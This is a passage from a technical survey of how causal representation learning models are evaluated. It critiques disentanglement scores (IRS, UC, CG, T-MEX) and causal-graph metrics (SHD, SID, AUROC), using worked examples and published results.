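The more general remedy is to report a null baseline. The evaluator computes every metric on random codes, using the same number of codes, factors and samples as for the real model. Repeating this many times with new random codes shows the range of scores that chance can produce.

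A random baseline can also test what training contributes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions that kept some components frozen at random values. On the internal activations of language models, the partly frozen versions matched the trained ones in reconstruction, interpretability, prediction of known concepts and causal editing. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that training found meaningful features. The result doesn't show that the benchmarks reward pure noise, because these baselines, unlike a null encoder, still receive the data and can pass on information about it.

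### The checklist and its limits

Joshi and colleagues turn their results into a checklist, which comes down to five steps:

1. Compare the number of codes with the number of samples, and collect more samples or use fewer codes if the ratio exceeds 0.1.
2. Report the score of a null encoder of the same size.
3. Establish whether the factors are independent or correlated, and whether there are fewer codes than factors, the same number or more.
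4. With independent factors and one code per factor, use MCC, R² or DCI disentanglement. With correlated factors, prefer R². With surplus codes, use several metrics and compare the model with one that has as many codes as factors.
5. Do not treat a high MCC as proof of identifiability if samples are scarce or factors are correlated, or a high DCI disentanglement score as proof of disentanglement if there are surplus codes.

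The first step should use the formula for chance scores, or better, the null baseline itself, instead of the fixed ratio. Preferring R² in the fourth step makes sense only if the theorem guarantees recovery up to a linear mixture, since R² cannot confirm the stricter guarantee that each factor has a separate code.

To test the stricter claim that a model separates the factors, an evaluator can add a second baseline by randomly rotating the true factor values and computing MCC on the result. If these mixed factors score 0.95 on a dataset, a model's score of 0.97 is no evidence that it separated them.

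Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have limits. All the encoders were formulas, which separates a metric's faults from those of training but doesn't show how often the problematic cases arise in practice. A trained encoder could combine several faults, for example by dropping one factor, mixing two others and adding noise. The study also covers only continuous factors, not categories such as the type of object in an image, and it leaves out encoders that output a distribution over codes, as variational autoencoders do.

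## Scores designed for causally related or confounded factors

Factors can be related because one causes another, as in Pendulum, or because they are confounded by a third variable that influences both. In either case, a code for one factor also predicts the other, so it is hard to tell from MCC and R² whether a code mixes the two factors or encodes only one. The scores below are designed to distinguish the factor a code encodes from factors that are only related to it, by intervening on the factors or conditioning on them.

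### The interventional robustness score

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, proposed the interventional robustness score (IRS). It measures how far a code can move when its own factor stays fixed and the other factors change. Below, do(Z = v) means that the evaluator sets factor Z to the value v by intervention. For a code c and a target factor Zᵢ, the steps are:

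1. Set the target to v, let the other factors vary as usual, and average the code.
2. Keep the target at v, set the other factors to chosen values w, and average the code again. The gap between the two averages is the post-interventional disagreement: PIDA(v, w) = |E[c | do(Zᵢ = v)] − E[c | do(Zᵢ = v, others = w)]|.
3. Find the largest gap that any choice of w produces.
4. Average these largest gaps over the values v, weighted by how often each occurs. The result is called EMPIDA.
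5. Divide by the code's largest distance from its overall mean when all the factors can change, and subtract from 1:

IRS = 1 − EMPIDA / max |E[c | do(all factors = w)] − E[c]|

A score of 1 means that changing the other factors has no effect on the code. The evaluator scores each code against every factor, keeps each code's highest score, and averages these scores, giving more weight to codes with a larger range.

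Suppose both factors in the earlier mixed code c = Z₂ + 0.5Z₃ have mean 0 and range from −1 to 1. Z₃ can move the code by at most 0.5 when Z₂ is fixed, and the code can reach 1.5 when both vary, so its IRS for Z₂ is 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67. Correlation between the factors doesn't change this result as long as every combination of values still occurs, whereas the MCC of such mixtures rises with correlation.

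Because IRS uses the largest gap, it can reveal faults that average-based scores miss. Suter and colleagues trained five models on images with five factors. One code in a DIP-VAE model followed object size almost linearly and ranked in the top 18% of all codes on DCI disentanglement. But changing the object's position or orientation also changed the code's value a lot, and its IRS was in the bottom 4%. The two scores also ranked the models differently. DIP-VAE came first on DCI disentanglement but fourth on IRS, while β-TCVAE came last on DCI disentanglement but first on IRS.

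Evaluators rarely carry out the interventions and usually estimate IRS from a labelled dataset instead. They divide each factor into bins, group the images by the target's value, and compare the average code across combinations of the other factors. If confounding makes some combinations more common than others, a weighting formula corrects for it. The estimate requires a lot of data. Four factors with ten bins each have 10,000 combinations, and a Pendulum test set has about 1,400 images. Coarser bins reduce the number of combinations but make the score less sensitive.

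### Does IRS punish a model for learning causes?

Suter and colleagues assume that the factors may be confounded but do not cause each other. In *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025) argue that IRS is unsuitable for physical systems such as Pendulum. In their view, changing a cause must change the representation of its effect, so IRS would penalise a model for learning the true mechanism. They therefore left IRS out of their Pendulum results.

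We can test the objection with two codes for shadow length, keeping the light position at 80. One is measured from the drawn shadow, and the other is calculated only from the pendulum angle and the light position.

| Image | Code that reads the shadow | Code that calculates from angle and light |
|---|---|---|
| Original: angle 20, length 6.03 | 6.03 | 6.03 |
| Angle set to 0, shadow follows | 3.25 | 3.25 |
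| Length set to 5, angle still 20 | 5 | 6.03 |
| Length set to 5, angle set to 0 | 5 | 3.25 |

The objection describes the change from the first row to the second, where a correct code must change. But IRS fixes the target by intervention, so it compares images like those in the last two rows. In those rows, the code that encodes the shadow length stays at 5, and its IRS for shadow length is 1. The other code scores 0 because angle and light can change it just as much when the shadow length is fixed as when it is free. So IRS, as defined, doesn't penalise a model for learning that causes change their effects. Ong and colleagues themselves describe the target as "held fixed" when they use IRS on another dataset.

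The difficulty lies in the data, because ordinary Pendulum images never show combinations that the geometry rules out, such as a shadow of length 5 at angle 20 and light 80. The two codes agree on every image that does exist, so an estimate that groups images by shadow length gives both a score of about 1. Missing combinations therefore tend to make IRS too lenient, which is the opposite of what the objection implies.

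The weighting formula of Suter and colleagues assumes that every combination of factor values occurs. Suppose two factors are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and are always equal, and a code copies the first factor exactly. When that factor is 1, the weights on the available images add up to only 0.5, so the formula computes an average code of 0.5 instead of 1. The interventional robustness score (IRS) is then 0.5 for a perfect code. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 corrects the score in this example, but a code that copied the second factor would then also score 1.

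Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian (2021) observed the lenient case in *On Causally Disentangled Representations*. They made 432 images in which every cylinder was red, every cone green and every cube blue. Four models had an IRS of 0.99, although traversals of one showed that the same codes controlled both shape and colour. One model scored 0.99 after ten passes through the data, when its reconstructions were still poor.

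A simulator can generate images of factor combinations missing from the dataset. Pendulum's drawing program takes the four factors as separate numbers, so an evaluator can draw a shadow that is inconsistent with the positions of the pendulum and the light. But the encoder has never seen such an image, and its codes may shift because the input is unfamiliar. A low interventional robustness score (IRS) on these images is therefore ambiguous, while a high one is strong evidence that the code follows its own factor.

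IRS is still used. Komanduri and colleagues evaluated their causal model with it on Pendulum, and *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) includes it among the four scores that determine its main ranking of models. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) compared IRS with other scores at several levels of dependence between factors. Most of the correlations were weak or negative, but IRS correlated strongly on every dataset with minimality, which measures whether a code carries anything beyond its own factor.

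### Unconfoundedness and counterfactual generativeness

Reddy and colleagues proposed two further scores for factors that are confounded but do not cause each other. **Unconfoundedness** (UC) checks whether different factors use different codes. For each factor, the evaluator picks the ρ codes with the highest IRS, where ρ is a number chosen in advance. If Cᵢ is the set of codes for factor i and there are n factors:

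UC = 1 − average over pairs (i, j) of |Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ| / |Cᵢ ∪ Cⱼ|

The fraction is the number of shared codes divided by the number of codes that either factor uses. If one factor uses codes 1, 2 and 3 and another uses codes 2, 3 and 6, they share two of four codes, and UC is 0.5. A score of 1 means that the factors share no codes, and 0 means that they all use the same codes.

UC changes in coarse steps when ρ is 1. Five factors form ten pairs, so each pair that shares a code lowers the score by 0.1. On dSprites, six of the eight models that Reddy and colleagues tested scored exactly 0.90, which means one pair of factors shared a code.

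UC also has the weakness of IRS. In the 432 images of coloured shapes, grouping by shape is the same as grouping by colour, so every code has the same IRS for both factors. The evaluator must then pick the same codes for both, and UC is 0 for any encoder, even one with separate codes for outline and colour. All four models scored 0, as any model would on these images, though Reddy and colleagues interpret the result as UC correctly detecting a failure.

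**Counterfactual generativeness** (CG) tests the decoder as well. For each image and each factor i, the evaluator makes two edits. One replaces the codes in Cᵢ with baseline values, usually the values furthest from the current ones. The other replaces all the remaining codes. A trained classifier then reports how far each edit changes the probability of the factor's original value. With Δᵢ for the average change from editing the factor's own codes and Δ₋ᵢ for the average change from editing the rest:

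CG = average over factors of |Δᵢ − Δ₋ᵢ|

Ideally Δᵢ is 1 and Δ₋ᵢ is 0, so CG is 1. But because CG takes an absolute value, it would also be 1 if the codes in Cᵢ did nothing and the remaining codes controlled the factor completely. Reporting Δᵢ and Δ₋ᵢ separately would distinguish the two cases. The paper's algorithm also differs from its formula by taking the absolute value for each image before averaging, which can raise the score but not lower it.

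The objection that Ong and colleagues raise against IRS applies much better to CG. Suppose a perfect Pendulum model recomputes the shadow whenever a user edits the angle or the light. Editing the length code changes the shadow length, but so does editing the other codes, because they include the angle. Both Δ values for shadow length are then close to 1, so their difference is close to 0, and the same holds for shadow position. Angle and light would each score 1, so the perfect model would have a CG of about 0.5. CG scores such a model fairly only if the evaluator switches off the recomputation and sends the edited codes straight to the decoder.

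### Results on CANDLE

Reddy and colleagues tested the scores on CANDLE, a set of 12,546 rendered images of an object in front of a realistic background, with six confounded factors. The table gives their results with five codes per factor. The semi-supervised models were trained with labels for 10% of the images, and the last model also used the object's position during training.

| Model | IRS | DCI disentanglement | UC | CG |
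|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| FactorVAE | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Semi-supervised FactorVAE | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| The same with object positions | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

FactorVAE has the highest IRS, yet its factors share most of their codes. The models had 64 codes and the six factors needed only 30, so a shortage of codes can't explain the overlap. Labels roughly doubled UC but barely changed CG. Reddy and colleagues attribute much of the models' CG to the background scene, which the models reconstructed well, while small foreground objects often disappeared.

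Ong and colleagues later reported much higher UC on CANDLE. Their model, LANCA, scored 0.52 with five codes per factor, against 0.43 for CausalVAE without labels and 0.27 for FactorVAE. They chose every model's settings by this same UC score, computed with the true factors. They also used only 12 codes, so six factors with five codes each had to share some, which by a simple count capped UC at about 0.81. LANCA also had the highest IRS, at 0.80. But with one code per factor its CG was 0.061, almost the same as β-VAE's 0.062, so the better separation didn't give users better control over the images.

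### Measurement models and T-MEX

Yao and colleagues start from what a method promises. They treat each code, or block of codes, as a measurement of certain factors, much as a thermometer reading is a measurement of temperature. A measurement model lists which factors each code should depend on:

cⱼ = hⱼ(the factors that code j should measure)

The function hⱼ can have any shape. The list usually comes from an identifiability theorem, but it can also come from the causal question that the codes will be used to answer. A code that should depend on a single factor measures it exclusively.

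The test-based measurement exclusivity score (T-MEX) compares this list with the data:

1. Write the measurement model as a table V, with Vᵢⱼ = 1 if code j should depend on factor i and 0 otherwise.
2. For every pair, test the hypothesis that code j is independent of factor i given all the other factors. In other words, test whether factor i adds any information about the code once the other factors are known.
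3. Record the results in a second table W, with Wᵢⱼ = 1 if the test rejects independence and 0 otherwise.
4. Count the entries in which the two tables differ. This count is the Hamming distance between them.

T-MEX = number of pairs (i, j) with Vᵢⱼ ≠ Wᵢⱼ

A lower T-MEX is better, and the same codes can pass or fail depending on what the method guarantees. In the earlier example, c₁ = Z₁, c₂ = Z₂ + 0.5Z₃ and c₃ = 0.5Z₂ + Z₃. If the theorem guarantees one factor per code, then with enough data the tests find two links that shouldn't exist, from Z₃ to c₂ and from Z₂ to c₃, so T-MEX is 2 unless the factors are perfectly correlated. If the theorem guarantees only that c₂ and c₃ depend on Z₂ and Z₃ in some combination, V already contains both links and T-MEX is 0.

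Even perfect codes rarely average 0, because tests make errors. Let α be the false positive rate of each test and β its power, which is the probability of detecting a link that exists. With N factors, M codes and K links in the measurement model, codes that fit the model satisfy:

E[T-MEX] ≤ α(MN − K) + (1 − β)K

The first term counts false alarms and the second counts missed links. For three factors with one code each, α = 0.05 and perfect power, the bound is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. The bound grows quickly with the number of pairs, so a perfect model with 57 codes for the 57 factors in CausalVerse's robot videos could average about 160 mismatches. T-MEX values from datasets with different numbers of factors are therefore not comparable unless each is reported with its bound.

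Yao and colleagues prove the bound for tests that each use a separate sample, and recommend a correction for multiple testing when the tests share one. The bound still holds with a shared sample, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the tests are independent. However, sharing makes errors more likely to occur together, so the result of a single run can be further from the average. The correction reduces false alarms but also lowers power, so the tests can miss real links.

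### Testing codes by the effects they estimate

A representation can also be judged by whether it gives the right answer to a causal question. Yao and colleagues call a measurement model causally valid for a quantity if replacing the true factors with the codes leaves that quantity unchanged.

How closely a code must match its factor depends on the factor's role in the analysis. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the average effect of a treatment on an outcome and has to adjust for a confounder. Any invertible function of the confounder is enough, because it carries the same information. If there are several confounders, their codes may even be entangled with each other. But the researcher needs the treatment and outcome in their original units. If one code is twice the treatment and another is three times the outcome, the estimated effect is 1.5 times the true one.

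Yao and colleagues tested this with a simulated confounder Z₁, a treatment T, an outcome Y and two consequences of the outcome, Z₂ and Z₃. All the noise terms e are independent and standard normal:

Z₁ = e₁

T = Z₁ + e_T

Y = T + Z₁ + e_Y

Z₂ = Y + Z₁ + e₂

Z₃ = Z₂ + Z₁ + e₃

The true effect of T on Y is 1. The researcher observes T and Y directly but sees Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ only through two nonlinear mixtures, one of Z₁ and Z₂ and the other of Z₁ and Z₃. The method should return Z₁, the factor that the mixtures share. Model A trained for about 50,000 steps and model B for only 51. Model C is model A with 0.2Z₂ − 0.1Z₃ added to its code.

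The first four columns of numbers below are averages over 50 datasets of 4,096 samples each. The last column is not from the paper. It is a rough estimate of what linear adjustment for each code would give, calculated from the equations and the R² values. These are enough for the estimate because all the factors are normally distributed, assuming that R² is the squared correlation.

| Model | T-MEX | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ | Estimated effect (true value 1) |
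|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 | 1.00 |
| B, barely trained | 1.18 | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 | 0.88 |
| C, deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 | 1.22 |

Model A's T-MEX is close to its bound of 0.1. Only two of the three possible links should be absent, and the tests gave six false positives in 50 datasets. Yao and colleagues found that T-MEX closely tracked the size of the bias, and the calculated effects are consistent with this. Model C would score much higher than model B on R² for the confounder, but its bias is larger because its code contains consequences of the outcome, and adjusting for those distorts the estimate.

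The equations also explain why mixing Z₂ and Z₃ into the code made it worse at predicting them. The reported values are consistent with model A's code being −Z₁. Adding 0.2Z₂ cancels part of that code because the two move in opposite directions, and the calculation then gives model C's lower values in the table.

A T-MEX of 0 doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate, though. For example, the code Z₁³ has a T-MEX of 0 because it depends only on Z₁ and is invertible. But a linear regression on Z₁³ can't fully adjust for Z₁, and the estimated effect in this simulation would be 27/21, or about 1.29. Yao and colleagues describe linear adjustment as unaffected by invertible changes to the confounder, which is true only when the change is linear. With nonlinear codes, the researcher needs a flexible regression.

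### The ant videos

The second test used ISTAnt, 44 videos from a randomised experiment in which biologists exposed some ants to a treatment and recorded how often the ants groomed each other. Only some of the videos have human annotations, so researchers train a classifier to label grooming in the rest and estimate the treatment's effect from its predictions. Yao and colleagues trained 2,400 classifiers on features from DINOv2, varying the architecture, training objective, other settings and random seed.

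Here T-MEX tests only whether the predicted label depends on the treatment once the true behaviour is known. If a classifier reports grooming more readily for treated ants than for untreated ants that behave the same way, it adds a false difference between the groups. Classifiers with this fault score 1, and the others score 0. Among classifiers with over 80% accuracy, those that scored 1 had significantly more bias in the estimated effect (p = 0.0047).

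The direction of this result is convincing, but the p-value probably overstates the evidence. The test treats the classifiers as independent, but they share the same videos and underlying features, and each configuration was run with ten random seeds. A small p-value also doesn't show how much bias a practitioner would avoid by choosing a classifier with a score of 0.

Some bias would remain in any case. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time for both grooming and non-grooming, in both groups of ants. Its errors don't depend on the treatment, so its T-MEX score is 0. But if the true grooming rates are 50% and 30%, the predicted rates are 50% and 34%, and the estimated effect is 16 percentage points instead of 20. An outcome classifier needs to do well on both accuracy and T-MEX because they measure different faults.

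T-MEX has a practical advantage over computing the bias directly, which requires annotated data that closely represent the whole experiment. T-MEX can use an unrepresentative selection of videos, provided the selection doesn't change how the predictions depend on behaviour and treatment.

### Two uses of R²

Yao and colleagues reject R² for causally related factors, while Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated factors. These positions are compatible because the two groups address different questions.

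Yao and colleagues test whether one code holds only its own factor by predicting each factor from that code alone. R² can't establish this, because when Z₂ and Z₃ are strongly correlated, a perfect code for Z₂ predicts Z₃ nearly as well as the mixed code c₂ does. Joshi and colleagues use all the codes at once in their probe, since they are testing whether the whole representation still holds all the factors. An R² of 1 for every factor shows that it does, however strongly the factors are correlated.

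Chen and colleagues similarly use MCC for single factors and R² for blocks on CausalVerse, and *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) does the same. Correlation between factors inflates MCC, so claims about single factors still need to be checked with a score such as T-MEX.

A regression can help with that claim if it predicts the code from the factors rather than the factors from the code. For c₂, it returns weights of 1 on Z₂ and 0.5 on Z₃, regardless of how the two factors are correlated. Unlike T-MEX, this regression also measures the size of the leak, although a linear regression fully describes only linear codes.

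### What T-MEX depends on

**Test power and sample size.** T-MEX counts every leak the tests detect equally, whatever its size. By a standard approximation, a test at the 5% level needs about 8/r² samples to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of r. That is 800 samples for r = 0.1 and 20,000 for r = 0.02. The same encoder can therefore score well on a small test set and badly on a large one, and a large enough sample will probably reveal some leak in any trained encoder. Models are comparable only on samples of the same size, and the count should be reported with a measure of leak size.

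Yao and colleagues note that no valid test of conditional independence can detect every kind of dependence when the conditioning variable is continuous. Their test checks whether a factor improves the prediction of the code's average value, so it would miss a factor that affected only the code's spread. In the simulation, they used linear regressions inside the test, which may overlook strongly nonlinear leaks. A low score is therefore good evidence only against the kinds of leak the test can detect.

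To use T-MEX, the evaluator needs the true value of every relevant factor for every test image and must know which code should measure which factor. For an unsupervised model, the evaluator must first match codes to factors, preferably on separate data. If a code also contains an unrecorded factor, such as background brightness, T-MEX can't count that leak. If brightness is also correlated with a recorded factor, the test may wrongly count a leak from that factor instead.

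T-MEX's conditional independence tests need each factor to vary when the others are held fixed, and in the original Pendulum images none does. The pendulum angle and light position determine both shadow quantities, and the light position and shadow position together determine the angle. Given the other three factors, the fourth is constant and therefore independent of every code. A valid test will then almost never find a link, so all four expected links count as missing, and T-MEX is about 4 for both perfect and scrambled codes. Ong and colleagues added random noise to the shadow quantities in their version of Pendulum, which makes the tests possible. But the noise is only a tenth of each quantity's standard deviation, so the tests may need large samples to find any links.

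## Scoring the recovered causal graph

A causal representation learning model also outputs arrows between its codes, and an evaluator compares these arrows with the true graph. Most scores for this comparison come from causal discovery, where the variables are already measured. Learned codes need extra steps before the comparison, and each step can change the result.

### Counting wrong arrows

**Structural Hamming distance (SHD)** is the number of arrows one must add, delete or reverse to turn the estimated graph into the true one. A lower SHD is better, and 0 means the graphs are identical.

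Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, count a reversed arrow as one error in the SHD. Counting the arrows that appear in only one of the two graphs gives two errors, because the original arrow is missing and the reversed one is extra. The choice can change how models rank. A model that reverses two of Pendulum's four arrows has an SHD of 2 under the first convention and 4 under the second, while a model that misses three arrows scores 3 under both. Taeb, Guo and Henckel (2025), in *Model-oriented graph distances via partially ordered sets*, note that researchers have proposed other weights for the different kinds of mismatch.

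**Precision** is the share of estimated arrows that are correct, and **recall** is the share of true arrows that the model found. **F1** combines them. With TP for correct arrows, FP for false ones and FN for missed ones:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A reversed arrow counts as both a false arrow and a missed one. The table scores five estimates of the true graph X→Y→Z.

| Estimated graph | SHD, reversal = 1 | SHD, reversal = 2 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
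|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X→Y→Z and X→Z | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| X→Y only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| X←Y→Z | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X←Y←Z | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No arrows | 2 | 2 | – | 0 | 0 |

SHD can favour an empty graph when true arrows are rare. Suppose the true graph has 20 arrows and a model finds 15 of them but adds 16 false ones. Its SHD is 21, which is worse than the empty graph's 20. F1 reverses the ranking, with 0.59 for the model's graph and 0 for the empty one.

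### Counting wrong interventions

The first three estimates in the table all have an SHD of 1 under the usual convention, but they are not equally useful for predicting interventions. Peters and Bühlmann proposed the **structural intervention distance (SID)** to capture this difference. It considers every ordered pair of variables and checks whether the estimated graph leads to the right effect of one on the other:

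1. If the outcome is a parent of the cause in the estimated graph, predict no effect.
2. Otherwise, compute the effect by adjusting for the cause's parents in the estimated graph, which means comparing cases with equal values of those parents and averaging the results: p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(y | x, parents) p(parents).
3. Count the pair as an error if this gives the wrong answer for at least one distribution that fits the true graph.

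With three variables there are six pairs. The true graph is again X→Y→Z.

| Effect | Truth | X→Z added | X→Y reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X on Y | Yes | No adjustment: correct | Predicts no effect: wrong |
| X on Z | Yes | No adjustment: correct | Adjusts for Y, which blocks the effect: wrong |
| Y on X | None | Predicts no effect: correct | No adjustment, so it mistakes correlation for an effect: wrong |
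| Y on Z | Yes | Adjusts for X: correct | No adjustment: correct |
| Z on X | None | Predicts no effect: correct | Adjusts for Y and finds no effect: correct |
| Z on Y | None | Predicts no effect: correct | Predicts no effect: correct |

The extra arrow therefore gives an SID of 0 and the reversed arrow an SID of 3. In larger graphs, a single reversal can make more pairs wrong. Peters and Bühlmann give a five-variable example in which one reversed arrow makes 8 of the 20 pairs wrong, the most any single error can cause in a graph of that size.

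They proved that SID is zero exactly when the estimated graph contains every arrow of the true graph, even if it also contains extra arrows. SID can be above zero when the estimate contains only correct arrows but misses some. For example, the estimate whose only arrow is X→Y has a SID of 2, because Z has no parents in it and the unadjusted correlations of Z with X and Y are therefore treated as effects of Z.

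SID is therefore lenient towards surplus arrows. A graph with every possible arrow in the right causal order scores 0, although its SHD can be as high as p(p − 1)/2 for p variables. Surplus arrows still matter in practice, because adjusting for more variables makes effects harder to estimate from limited data. SID can also be lenient towards a graph with no arrows, which scores 3 here, the same as the graph with the reversed arrow. The empty graph implies that X does not affect Y, yet SID counts the pair as correct because the effect of X on Y can be estimated without adjustment.

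*Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) describes the structural intervention distance (SID) as a count of intervention targets, but SID counts the pairs of target and outcome variables for which the estimated graph gives the wrong intervention effect. If the true graph is X→Y→Z and the estimate reverses X→Y, only two targets, X and Y, have any wrong effects, but the SID is 3. SID also depends on which graph is treated as the true one. If the true graph is X→Y→Z plus the edge X→Z, and the estimate omits X→Z, the SID is 1. Swapping the two graphs gives 0.

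Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024) generalised SID to the **adjustment identification distance (AID)**, which allows other rules for choosing what to adjust for. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) uses the ancestor version, which adjusts for all the treatment's direct and indirect causes in the estimated graph. In the example with the omitted X→Z, X is still an ancestor of Z through Y, so ancestor AID is 0. The score is zero whenever every variable's true ancestors are also its ancestors in the estimated graph, so it mainly tests causal order.

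### Edge strengths and thresholds

Many models output a strength for every possible arrow instead of a finished graph. The evaluator then has to choose a threshold and count only the arrows above it as part of the graph. Suppose a model gives X→Y a strength of 0.9, X→Z 0.5, Y→Z 0.4, and each of the three reverse arrows 0.1. A threshold of 0.3 keeps all three forward arrows, while a threshold of 0.45 drops Y→Z.

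| Threshold | Arrows kept | SHD | F1 | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | X→Y, X→Z, Y→Z | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.45 | X→Y, X→Z | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.60 | X→Y | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.95 | None | 2 | 0 | 3 |

No threshold recovers the true graph, and SHD is the same at 0.30 and 0.60 even though the two resulting graphs differ by two arrows. Choosing the threshold with the best score also requires knowing the true graph, so the evaluator should fix the threshold in advance or choose it on separate datasets.

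The **area under the ROC curve (AUROC)** doesn't require choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of true arrows kept against the share of absent arrows kept as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true arrow is stronger than a randomly chosen absent one, with ties counting as half. In the example, two true arrows and four absent ones give eight comparisons. The true arrow is stronger in seven, so AUROC is 0.88. Random strengths give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

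AUROC can be high for a useless graph when most possible arrows are absent from the true graph. With 20 variables and 20 true arrows, 360 of the 380 possible arrows are absent. If 36 of the absent arrows score higher than every true arrow and the rest score lower, AUROC is 0.90, even though the 36 highest-scoring arrows are all false.

### Matching codes to factors

To compare the graphs, evaluators usually reuse the one-to-one matching from MCC and relabel the learned graph accordingly.

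Mistakes in the matching carry over to the graph. Suppose the model learns the correct graph, X→Y→Z, but X and Y are so strongly correlated that the matching swaps their codes. The relabelled graph is then Y→X→Z, which has an SHD of 3, an SID of 4 and an F1 of 0.

Choosing the matching that gives the best graph score can give a good score to a model that hasn't recovered the factors. Any learned chain of three variables can be relabelled to agree exactly with X→Y→Z, so a model with random codes connected in a chain would have an SHD of 0. The evaluator should therefore match codes to factors using only their values, preferably on separate data.

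### The arbitrary scale of codes

Even perfect codes can have any scale, and the weight of an arrow depends on the scales of the codes it connects. If Y = 0.9X plus noise and the codes are 10X and Y, the arrow between them has a weight of 0.09. Every threshold in the table above would remove this arrow, though the causal relationship is the same.

Scale can also change the graph a discovery algorithm finds. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald introduced VarSortRegress in 2021 to expose this problem. It sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. This often works on simulated data because each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds its own noise. For example, in the chain Y = 2X + noise and Z = 2Y + noise, where X and the noise terms have variance 1, the variances of X, Y and Z are 1, 5 and 21, so sorting them gives the correct order.

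Now suppose the codes are 5X, Y and Z/10. Their variances are 25, 5 and 0.21, so the algorithm returns X←Y←Z, which gets all six effects wrong. The SID rises from 0 to 6, even though the encoder has recovered every factor perfectly up to scale.

Varsortability measures how well the order of the variances agrees with the causal order. It is the share of directed paths along which variance rises from start to end, with ties counting as half. In this example it is 1 for the factors and 0 for the rescaled codes. If the evaluator standardises all codes to variance 1, varsortability becomes 0.5, and sorting by variance is no better than guessing.

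Scale also affects differentiable methods, which learn a matrix of edge weights by gradient descent, much as the causal layer of CausalVAE does. In *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, Yi, He and colleagues (2025) tested 12 discovery algorithms on more than 2,400 simulated datasets that violated common assumptions in eight ways. Judged by SHD and SID, the differentiable methods were robust in the commonly used scenarios, except when the scale of the variables changed.

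Standardising the codes before running discovery is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't remove every clue to the causal order. Kugler and colleagues point out that in common benchmarks, the share of a variable's variance that the other variables explain also tends to follow this order, and standardising leaves that share unchanged.

### A correct graph on entangled codes

A recovered graph can score perfectly even when the codes do not fully recover the factors. Yao and colleagues simulated 100 models with three factors, in which Z₁ causes Z₂ and both cause Z₃. Two codes each held one factor, and the third was a weighted sum of Z₁ and Z₂. To infer the graph from the codes, they used LiNGAM, an algorithm that infers the direction of linear effects from non-Gaussian noise. SHD was 0 in 77 of the 100 cases. They conclude that evaluators should always read SHD together with a measure of whether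 the codes recovered the factors.

The simulation is an extreme case, however, because the noise in Z₂ had a weight of at most 0.02, while the effect of Z₁ had a weight of at least 1. If the noise terms have equal variance, Z₁ and Z₂ have a correlation above 0.999, as do the mixed code and Z₁. MCC would therefore also be almost perfect, so the accompanying recovery score must be able to detect mixing between correlated factors, as T-MEX can.

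The same thing can happen with ordinary amounts of noise. Let X and the noise terms e be independent with variance 1:

Y = X + e₁

Z = 2X + Y + e₂

Suppose the codes for X and Z are perfect, but the code for Y is c = Y + X. Substituting c for Y gives:

c = 2X + e₁

Z = X + c + e₂

The codes have the same three arrows as the factors, so a perfect discovery algorithm would get an SHD of 0, an SID of 0 and an F1 of 1. The MCC would be 0.98. But setting c to a fixed value would not fix Y, because Y = c − X would still vary with X.

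### How iCReN-T is scored

*Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (Yamada, Morioka and Kawahara, 2026) uses a protocol that addresses several of these problems. Its method, iCReN, learns codes from time series and estimates two graphs, one with arrows between factors at the same time step and one with lagged arrows from the previous step to the current one. The iCReN-T version learns by using differences in the noise to predict which environment or time period each sample came from.

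In the main test, five factors passed through a nonlinear mixing function to produce five observed variables. The same-time graph was a chain with four arrows, and each factor had two lagged parents. The researchers generated 65,536 samples from 256 environments for each of ten random seeds, then scored the models in four steps:

1. Match codes to factors as for the Pearson MCC.
2. Measure the strength of each arrow by how much the model's estimate of the target's noise changes with the source code, averaged over the test data. If a factor equals a function of its parents plus noise, recovering the noise requires the parents, so the estimate should change with them and with no other source.
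3. For each target, keep as many of the strongest sources as the target has true parents.
4. Compute F1 separately for same-time and lagged arrows, and report the mean and standard deviation over the ten seeds.

Scoring therefore uses the true parent counts, but training and model selection do not. The number of false arrows always equals the number of missed ones, so precision, recall and F1 are identical. The score measures whether the true parents rank above the other candidates. It doesn't measure whether the model recovers the number of arrows, so it doesn't penalize a model for giving substantial strength to every arrow.

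The known counts also raise the score of a random ranking. For each same-time arrow, one of four candidates is correct, so a random ranking averages an F1 of 0.25. For lagged arrows, two of five are correct, so the average is 0.40. The table lists these values alongside the published results.

| Method | MCC | Same-time F1 | Lagged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCReN-T | 0.951 | 0.950 | 0.980 |
| iCReN-G | 0.940 | 0.700 | 0.980 |
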